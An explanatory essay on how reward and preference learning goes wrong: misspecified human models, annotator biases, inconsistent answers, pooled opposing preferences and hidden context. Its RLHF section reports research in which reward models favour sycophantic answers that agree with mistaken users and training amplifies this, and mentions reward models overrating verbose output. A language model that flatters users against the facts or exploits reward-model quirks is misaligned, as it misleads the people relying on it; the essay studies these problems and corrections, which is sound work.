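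Some wrong assumptions about behaviour do more harm than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner using the Boltzmann-rational model will still rank plans of action correctly if its noise scale is wrong, but is not guaranteed to if any other part of the model is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a badly wrong reward function. The shaping terms cancel at only one discount rate, so large terms can leave a large remainder at any other rate. These are worst-case results, but *Human irrationality* (2021) also found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour did more harm than the irrationality itself.

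### What a doctor's decisions reveal

A person who never errs can still reveal how strong their preferences are by choosing between gambles. If someone finds a guaranteed city break exactly as good as a 70% chance of the beach and a 30% chance of staying at home, the value they place on the city break is 70% of the way from the value of home to the value of the beach. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent choices between such gambles determine the rewards except for an added constant and the unit.

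Many everyday decisions are lotteries of this kind. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who is not having a heart attack or by failing to treat someone who is. Let the first mistake have a loss of c and the second a loss of 1 − c. Scaling the losses to add up to 1 does not change the doctor's decisions, because they depend only on the ratio of the losses.

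If the patient's records and test results imply a probability q of a heart attack, treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The doctor does best to treat when

$$(1-c)\,q\;\ge\;c\,(1-q),\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad q\ge c$$

The doctor therefore starts to treat when the probability of a heart attack reaches c. A doctor who starts at 10% regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer can find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor's decisions switch, much as Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prize at which a player became indifferent.

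How many decisions this takes depends on how many patients fall near the switch. Laidlaw and Russell write ε for the precision wanted in c, which is a different quantity from the probability gap, and p_c for the density of patients near c. The chance that a given patient's q lies within ε above c is then at least p_c ε, and likewise below. The observer's estimate can be off by more than ε only if one of these two ranges contains none of the m patients, so

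$$P(\text{error}>\varepsilon)\;\le\;2\left(1-p_c\,\varepsilon\right)^m\;\le\;2e^{-m\,p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

It is therefore enough to observe

$$m=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions to keep the chance of a larger error below δ. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and finding c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

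Ten times the precision takes only ten times as many decisions, compared with a hundred times as many for a noisy majority vote. This is because this doctor never errs, so each patient near the switch rules out some values of c for certain.

We learn nothing about the trade-off c from obvious cases. If tests always showed for certain whether a patient was having a heart attack, every doctor would treat the patients who were and send the rest home, whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertain cases, any method of estimating c will, for some value of c, be off by ε or more at least half the time, however many decisions it observes. We learn a doctor's values from decisions about patients for whom treating and not treating are almost equally good.

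Real doctors also take shortcuts. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the observer can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements and find c at the same rate as before. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the number of decisions required for the guarantee grows as 1/ε². The guarantee also requires a limit on how closely another shortcut, combined with a different value of c, could match the doctor's decisions. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, the observer can't determine c, even with unlimited data.

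The method also assumes that the observer knows each patient's true probability of a heart attack, and that the doctor judges it correctly and minimises expected harm. If a doctor who intends to treat at a risk of 10% or more consistently believes the risk to be twice what it is, they will start treating when the true risk is 5%. The observer will then conclude that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually regards it as nine times as bad. Observing more patients will make the observer more confident in the wrong figure.

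## Errors in feedback that more data do not remove

Systematic errors in annotators' answers, like the doctor's overestimates of risk, reverse weak preferences before strong ones.

### A constant lean

Suppose annotators tend to favour longer answers. A is better than B by Δ, but B is longer, and its length affects annotators' choices as much as an extra b of reward would. If b is the size of this lean, the chance that an annotator chooses A is

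$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-b)}}$$

If A is better than B by 0.1 but annotators lean toward B by 0.3, they choose as if B were better by 0.2, so A gets only 45% of the votes. With 101 votes, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With 2,400 votes, which would be enough for 95% confidence if there were no lean, the majority is right less than one time in a million.

| Reward gap Δ | Votes for the better option, no lean | Lean of 0.3 towards the worse option | Lean of 0.3 towards the better option |
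|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 59.9% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 66.8% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.6% | 90.9% |

The same lean does not reverse a gap of 1, but it roughly doubles the number of votes needed for 95% confidence, from about 10 to about 21. A lean reverses a pair when it favours the worse option and is larger than the gap. If longer answers are better half the time, a lean towards length reverses about half of the pairs with gaps below 0.3 and exaggerates the preference in the other half, so the longer answer wins all of these pairs in the long run.

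Developers can remove some leans through task design. If annotators lean towards whichever answer they see first, the developer can show A first to half of them and B first to the other half. The chance of choosing A is then the average of the logistic function at Δ + b and Δ − b, which is above one half whenever A is better. With a gap of 0.1 and a lean of 0.3, it is 52.4%, almost the same as without the lean. This works because appearing first does not make an answer better. A lean towards longer answers is harder to remove, because a developer cannot swap the lengths of two answers without rewriting them, and some readers want more detail.

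### Lopsided noise

Errors that average out to zero can also reverse an order. Suppose two programs do the same job, and A handles a rare case that B gets wrong but is harder to read. With probability 0.6, an annotator misses this advantage and perceives A as worse by 1. With probability 0.4, the annotator notices it and perceives A as better by 4. On average, A is better by

$$0.6\times(-1)+0.4\times 4=1$$

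If A is better than B but some annotators miss its advantage, B may still win 60% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit then estimates A's score minus B's as ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. More votes only make that wrong estimate more precise, because a vote doesn't record how much better A seemed to those who noticed its advantage.

The true gap is 1, but the annotator perceives it as 2 too low 60% of the time and 3 too high 40% of the time. If A's true lead were anything below 2, B would still get 60% of the votes. If it were above 2, the annotator would always choose A, so clear preferences survive this kind of noise too.

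The standard models rule this problem out by assuming that the disturbances for both options are independent and follow the same distribution. Their difference is then symmetric around zero, even when the distribution itself is skewed, like the Gumbel. The assumption fails when one option has a merit or flaw that is easy to miss and the other does not. A persuasive answer with a hidden error can therefore win most comparisons even if the error makes it worse on average.

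### Answers that share an error

Annotators can also make the same mistake on one pair even if they have no consistent bias across pairs. They may follow the same ambiguous guideline or believe the same false rumour. An AI judge asked about one pair a hundred times may also repeat the same mistake each time.

Suppose each answer has variance σ² and any two answers about the pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n answers contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so it is

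$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

Since m independent answers would have a variance of σ²/m, the n correlated answers are worth

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, a hundred answers are worth about 17 independent ones, a thousand are worth 19.6, and no number is worth more than 20.

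With a correlation of 0.05, the whole group's chance of choosing A typically shifts by about 11 percentage points in either direction. At a gap of 0.1, the better option's advantage is only 2.5 points, so even with unlimited votes the majority would pick it only about 59% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence would require a correlation below about 0.0009. At a gap of 1, a developer can compensate for the 0.05 correlation by collecting about 23 votes instead of 11.

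If the shared mistakes differ from one pair to the next, a reward model that pools many pairs can average them out.

### Leans towards length, style and agreement

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward models that give high scores to repetitive, overly verbose or stylistically exaggerated outputs that people judge poorly. This can happen even when a reward model fits its preference data well, because optimising a language model against it produces more of the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates.

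Answers can also earn undeserved reward by agreeing with the user. A sycophantic language model endorses the user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures how often public reward models favour such answers. The researchers added user pressure to factual questions from existing benchmarks, such as a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128.

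On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first reply, and similar across benchmarks and reward models. These figures do not directly measure whether annotators favour agreement, because a reward model may also score a correction poorly if it cannot recognise the right answer. But Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities.

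Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, this bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person holds the misconception. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

### How training amplifies a lean

The factor e^(βr) in RLHF magnifies bias in the learned reward just as it magnifies noise. Suppose a language model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.3 higher than correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 25% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 10.

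When there are many possible answers of each kind, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the original rate, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with a mistaken user, so moderate training changes its behaviour little.

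When β is small, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, that depends in turn on the average log-odds in comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement can win most of these comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, suppose annotators choose agreement 60% of the time over nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, which is unusually clear. The average log-odds are

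$$\frac{9\times 0.41-4.60}{10}\approx-0.09$$

so the reward model favours correction on average. One strong preference outweighs nine weak ones. When β is large, the highest rewards count most, and a few very high-scoring answers of either kind can decide the direction.

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction by sampling N answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the other prompts.

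They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty of

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from answers that agree with a mistaken user, whenever this number is positive. In the example with one score for each kind of answer, the penalty is 0.3, exactly the size of the lean. It stops training from making agreement more common but does not remove any sycophancy the original model already had. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which users are mistaken. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they note that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

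### When the learner misunderstands the question people answer

A learner can also introduce a systematic error by using the wrong model of how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studied comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, which the paper calls its partial return. The paper proposes that people instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions.

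Suppose a traveller loses 1 unit of reward for every step until they reach a goal, and starts six steps away. In one clip the traveller takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a tie. The proposed model uses the regret of each clip, meaning how much the decisions in it reduce the total reward the traveller can still achieve. If nothing about the results is random, this is

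$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big(\text{partial return}+V(\text{end})\big)$$

where V is the best total reward available from a given position. Walking towards the goal has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and walking away has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the difference in regret, predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

A learner that assumes people compare partial returns cannot explain a strong preference for steps towards the goal if every step carries the same penalty, so it wrongly infers an extra reward for those steps. The two models can also predict opposite choices, as when one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second shows better driving.

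Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best plans as the true one. Comparisons based on partial return do not guarantee this in several cases, including when people choose without noise. They also collected people's preferences between clips from a grid-based game. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that fitted people's preferences better. But the model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they lack expertise.

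*Human irrationality* describes a similar mistake in inverse reinforcement learning. A person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they don't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes the person makes only random errors will infer that the nearby reward is not much worse than the distant one, so a strong preference can look like a near-tie.

### Why behaviour alone does not separate values from biases

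A learner cannot always separate people's biases from their values using the same data. If annotators choose A 45% of the time, they may value A more by 0.1 but have a bias of 0.3 towards B, or they may value B more by 0.2 and have no bias. Both explanations predict the same answers, so collecting more answers does not help the learner tell which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the much more general result that any reward function fits a person's behaviour. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and limits. The learner can observe only the behaviour, p(R), and they assume it already knows this perfectly, so further observation cannot help. Any reward function fits because there is always a planner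 that ignores R and does what the person does.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. To test whether this would help, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person values nothing and follows a fixed set of habits.
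- The person values doing exactly what they do and always succeeds.
- The person values not doing what they do and always fails.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any explanation of a person's behaviour reproduces that behaviour. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three explanations above. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest possible explanation, so a preference for simplicity cannot rule them out.

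Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior also fails to distinguish their values from the exact opposite. Someone who loves bread and is good at getting it behaves just like someone who hates bread and is equally bad at avoiding it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few lines of code, so the two explanations are about equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they cannot prove it, that any realistic explanation is considerably more complex than these. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since a language could have a one-character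 command for the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what counts as a mistake or which values are plausible. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They do not conclude that value learning is impossible. People already make such assumptions about one another. If someone runs for a train and misses it, almost everyone would agree that the person wanted to catch it.

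A modest assumption can be enough to remove a particular error. For example, if a developer assumes that nobody values an answer for its position on the screen, showing answers in both orders separates a bias towards the first answer from real preference. Other evidence, such as how long people take to choose, can help with an unknown noise scale, but interpreting it also requires assumptions.

Shah and colleagues (2019) also tried to learn a person's biases from that person's behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

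### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person is perfect, and Hong and colleagues show that even small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the learned reward. For any set of observed actions in a task with a continuous range of actions, they construct a person who differs only slightly from the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, a pattern they consider unlikely in practice.

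They then prove a more reassuring result. Suppose that, for any action, the logarithm of its probability is a sufficiently curved concave function of the reward parameters, for both the person and the model. Then

$$\text{average squared error in the reward parameters}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{model error}$$

where c measures the curvature and the model error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the model's. A better model therefore gives a better guarantee.

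This guarantee does not ensure that near-ties are ordered correctly. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and a lean of 0.3, the model error is only about 0.011. For choices close to an even split, c is about 0.25, so the bound on the squared error is about 0.09. This allows an error of 0.3 in the gap, which is the error the lean causes. The learned reward is close to the true one but still puts the two options in the wrong order.

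Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simple navigation games with simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling random events. They also used data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the learner's model came closer to the players' actual behaviour. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, so the test left little room for the ambiguities that arise with more complex values.

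*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* argues against measuring error by the distance between reward functions, because two reward functions that are both close to zero are close to each other even if they rank all plans in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently reward functions rank plans. They prove that reward functions with nearly opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational model. They also question whether the curvature condition usually holds.

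Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it is easier to get only the best plans right. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour will still find them if, in every situation, the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. A lean of 0.3 towards a worse action breaks this condition only where the best action leads by less than 0.3, so the learner can still be right about the clearer choices.

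Combining several kinds of feedback may also help. In a small grid-based test, *MAVRL* (2026) found that doing so compensated in most cases when the learner had the wrong model of one kind of feedback. The benefit depends on each kind having different errors. If the same annotators favour long answers in both comparisons and ratings, combining the two will not remove that bias.

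## What an even split of answers can mean

If 1,000 people choose between A and B and the votes split 510 to 490, a Bradley–Terry fit scores A 0.04 higher than B. People may share a slight preference for A, but at least four other explanations fit the same count. Everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random. About half may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. People may be unable to rank the two, as with careers that are good in very different ways. Or they may have had no view until they were asked.

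*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which opposed preferences produced an even split. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported privileges for the ethnic groups classed as Bumiputera and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A learner that saw only the national totals would infer that people were nearly indifferent between the two options.

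More detailed data can separate some of these explanations:

| Explanation | How often one person's two answers agree | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 50% | Any noticeable improvement to A makes people favour A |
| Small shared preference (gap 0.1) | 50.1% | A leads slightly in every group, given enough votes |
| Firm, opposed preferences | 100% | Two different people agree only about half the time |
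| Options people cannot rank | 50% to 100% | A noticeable improvement to A does not settle the choice |
| No settled preference | Near 50%, or higher if the wording stays the same | Answers change with the wording |

### Asking the same person twice

The agreement formula for two annotators also applies to one person who answers twice independently. If p_i is that person's chance of choosing A, the two answers agree with probability 1/2 + 2(p_i − 1/2)². For two people picked at random, the population average takes the place of p_i. Averaging the first quantity over everyone and subtracting the second leaves

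$$P(\text{one person agrees with themselves})-P(\text{two people agree})=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The difference is zero if everyone has the same chance of choosing A, and one half if people are firmly and evenly divided. Asking a few dozen people twice is enough to detect a large division. But asking twice cannot distinguish indifference from a small shared preference, since a gap of 0.1 raises agreement only from 50% to 50.1%. To detect a preference that small, a developer needs about 1,100 votes.

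In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions more than once. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six pairs of patients appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

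On one pair, 52.9% of answers favoured a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant over one who would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no elderly dependants. But participants gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time on average. This measure cannot fall below 50%, and tossing a coin for each of 20 answers would give about 59%. The mean and spread of the scores imply that two answers from the same participant agreed roughly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for two different participants.

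Most of that split therefore came from people who leaned in opposite directions. Fitting everyone's answers together gives a gap of 0.12, but a person who gives one answer 86.4% of the time has a gap of about 1.85. Participants who remembered their earlier answers would look more consistent than they were, so the true gaps may be smaller.

Weak preferences probably explain some of the remaining inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and found that people changed their minds more often when the model's scores for the two patients were close. Carelessness fits the data less well, because participants took longer when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average for this pair, compared with 9.1).

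People may also have changed how they weighed the patients' features. Models trained on different sessions of the same participant made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 89% for a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule and 73% for models of different people.

Such changes also occur with other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment about whether to sacrifice some people to save others. If everyone had answered at random, about half would have reversed their judgment.

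### Differences too small to notice

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C is also indifferent between A and C. Luce dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) because people cannot perceive every difference in value. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last, the person cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

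Luce called the resulting structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option has a value u, and a person prefers A to B only if

$$u(A)>u(B)+t$$

where t is the smallest difference the person notices. If the values differ by t or less, the person is indifferent.

If a person cannot notice differences in value smaller than a strict threshold t, their votes on a pair that close would split evenly no matter how many the learner collected. Comparing both options with a third could still reveal their order. Suppose t is 1 and the values of A, B and C are 1.1, 0.9 and 0. The person cannot tell A from B or B from C, but prefers A to C. Since A is noticeably better than C and B is not, A must have a higher value than B.

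Real perception is usually less clear-cut. Psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one that people judge correctly 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. When a difference is smaller than this, people still choose the better option slightly more than half the time, so enough votes can reveal the difference.

A forced choice also doesn't show whether people find both options acceptable. Chua and colleagues showed 20 Malaysian participants three AI responses to each prompt and let them accept any number of them. Three participants judged each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same outcome on about 80% of prompts. The result therefore shows that participants were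 willing to accept several responses, but not that they agreed on which ones. Accepting two responses also doesn't mean valuing them equally, since one may be barely good enough and the other excellent.

### Options that a person cannot rank

Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang use what is now called the small-improvement argument to show that these two judgments differ. Let A be the career in law, B the career in music, and A+ the same career in law with slightly higher pay.

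1. The person judges that neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. The person judges that A+ is better than A.
3. The person judges that A+ is still not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So if the three judgments are correct, A is neither better nor worse than B, and the two are not equally good. Raz calls such options incommensurable. Chang argues that some of them are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par.

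The main reply is that the person may not know which career is better. Suppose their estimate of the difference in value is centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Extra pay worth 0.1 raises the chance that law is better only from 50% to 52%, so they remain unsure. But they are certain that law with the extra pay is better than law without it, because nothing else differs. Uncertainty alone can therefore produce all three judgments, even if one career is better.

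Chang answers that the argument also works where such ignorance is hard to believe. A person tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant coffee doesn't taste better than the tea either. They don't seem to be missing any further fact about their own taste. Defenders of the uncertainty reply can say that people are sometimes unsure even about their own tastes.

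A semiorder can also produce the three judgments. For example, with a threshold of 1, A could have a value of 0, B 0.5 and A+ 1.2. The person notices that A+ is better than A but cannot tell B from either. A second improvement can rule this explanation out. If A++ is noticeably better than A+, its value is more than 2 above that of A, so no value of B can lie within 1 of both A and A++. If the person still cannot choose between B and any of the three versions of A, a fixed threshold cannot explain their judgments.

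Choice data can reveal part of this pattern. If A and B are exactly equal and the noise is the same for every pair, A+ should beat B as often as it beats A. If A+ beats A 90% of the time but B only 52% of the time, one of those assumptions is false. We can't tell which from these percentages alone, because a pair that is merely hard to judge would give the same result. More information or experience might help, since it should reduce the person's uncertainty but won't necessarily let them rank incommensurable options. Repeating the question helps less, because a person who cannot rank two options may pick at random each time or stick to their first choice.

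Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the term "preferential gap" for a pair of options when a person prefers neither but doesn't value them equally. Their example is the choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one with no political freedom. They cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

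A reward function cannot represent a preferential gap. It must rank one option higher or give both the same number, and if the numbers are equal, any improvement to one option would break the tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving each option a range of values, or a separate score for each kind of value. A system could then detect that the person faces a hard choice, though it would still need another way to decide what to do.

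### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before developers decide how to combine annotators' answers, they should find out whether those answers express preferences. They distinguish four things an answer can reflect: a non-attitude, where the person has no view; a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind; a measurement artifact, such as misreading the task; and a genuine preference, which can be weak.

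Consistency tests show an annotator the same item at different times, in different words or in a different order. Someone with no view should answer inconsistently even when the question stays the same. A preference constructed while answering is more likely to change with the wording. If one wording leads most people to choose A and another leads most to choose B, averaging the answers can give an even split that matches the responses to neither wording. These tests cannot detect annotators who consistently interpret a word such as "helpful" in different ways.

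Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to two datasets in which people gave ratings instead of choosing between options. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items from PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, annotators' scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content to non-attitudes. That 57% share is weak evidence about ratings in general, because they had selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on their judgment about whether the content gave people any basis for a preference.

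The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators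 would improve a reward model.

One objection is that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a model could fit the data but argue that the different kinds of answer need different treatment. For example, a developer might discard a non-attitude but reword the question that produced a constructed preference. Another objection is that annotators were just inattentive, but they reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They propose repeating some items in each annotation project, which is fairly cheap because even a small set would give some evidence about how stable the answers are.

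### Pooling people with opposed preferences

Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 5. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, A's share of the votes is

$$0.7\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}+0.3\times\frac{1}{1+e^{5}}=0.514$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 5. On average, B is better by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. But a single model fitted to everyone's votes gives A a lead of 0.055, which looks like a near-tie, and after about 3,600 votes the learner would be 95% confident that A is ahead. Increasing the minority's preference from 5 to 500 would hardly change the vote, because they already choose B more than 99% of the time.

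If each person answered twice, their two answers would agree 72% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from two different people. The learner could then tell that the near-tie came from pooling different people's answers. It would need many more answers to measure how strongly the minority preferred B, because the gap between the two options is so large for them.

The claim that B is better on average also assumes that strengths can be compared between people, but each person's gap is measured in units of their own noise scale. If the minority answered more carefully, so that their noise scale was a fifth of the majority's, a gap of 5 for them would equal a gap of 1 for the majority. A would then be better on average by 0.4, even though every choice probability would be the same.

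Economists have proposed using just-noticeable differences as a common unit, an idea that *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* discusses. In the example, this would favour B because it treats the minority's greater consistency as stronger feeling. Whether people who notice finer differences should count for more is an ethical question that we cannot settle with choice data.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

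*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the general case, in which something that affects people's answers is missing from the data used to train the reward model. This missing information, called hidden context, can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or which of two sets of instructions the annotator was following.

Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the assistant mention it less. That spares most users a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

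Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when feedback depends on hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is each option's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give every option its own score. The fit matches each option's average chance of winning, and a higher score means a higher predicted chance, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the options in the same order.

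The order of a close pair can therefore depend on a third option. Suppose 55% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.55. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so its Borda count is 0.725. The fitted model puts B first, but without C in the data it would put A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

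B may still be the better choice here, because 45% of people rank A last. The Borda count partly reflects the strength of preferences, because it scores options by their position in each person's ranking. But it cannot show whether a person's first and last choices differ slightly or enormously. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. For example, when 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, A has the higher average utility if everyone's preference is equally strong, but B does if the minority's preference is twice as strong.

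The Borda count also rewards exaggeration. A person who slightly prefers A to B can help A by falsely ranking B below C.

Opposed preferences can produce equal scores even when no pair splits evenly. If a third of people rank three options A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this cycle in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that some pooled data can't be fitted exactly by any reward function. An exact fit would need reward gaps equal to the log-odds of the votes, but reward gaps around a loop always add up to zero, and these log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, about 2.1. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score, although nobody is indifferent between them.

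Siththaranjan and colleagues detect hidden context by training a model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. An ordinary middling option loses to very good options and beats very bad ones. The model gives a wide range to an option that wins about half the time against both. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

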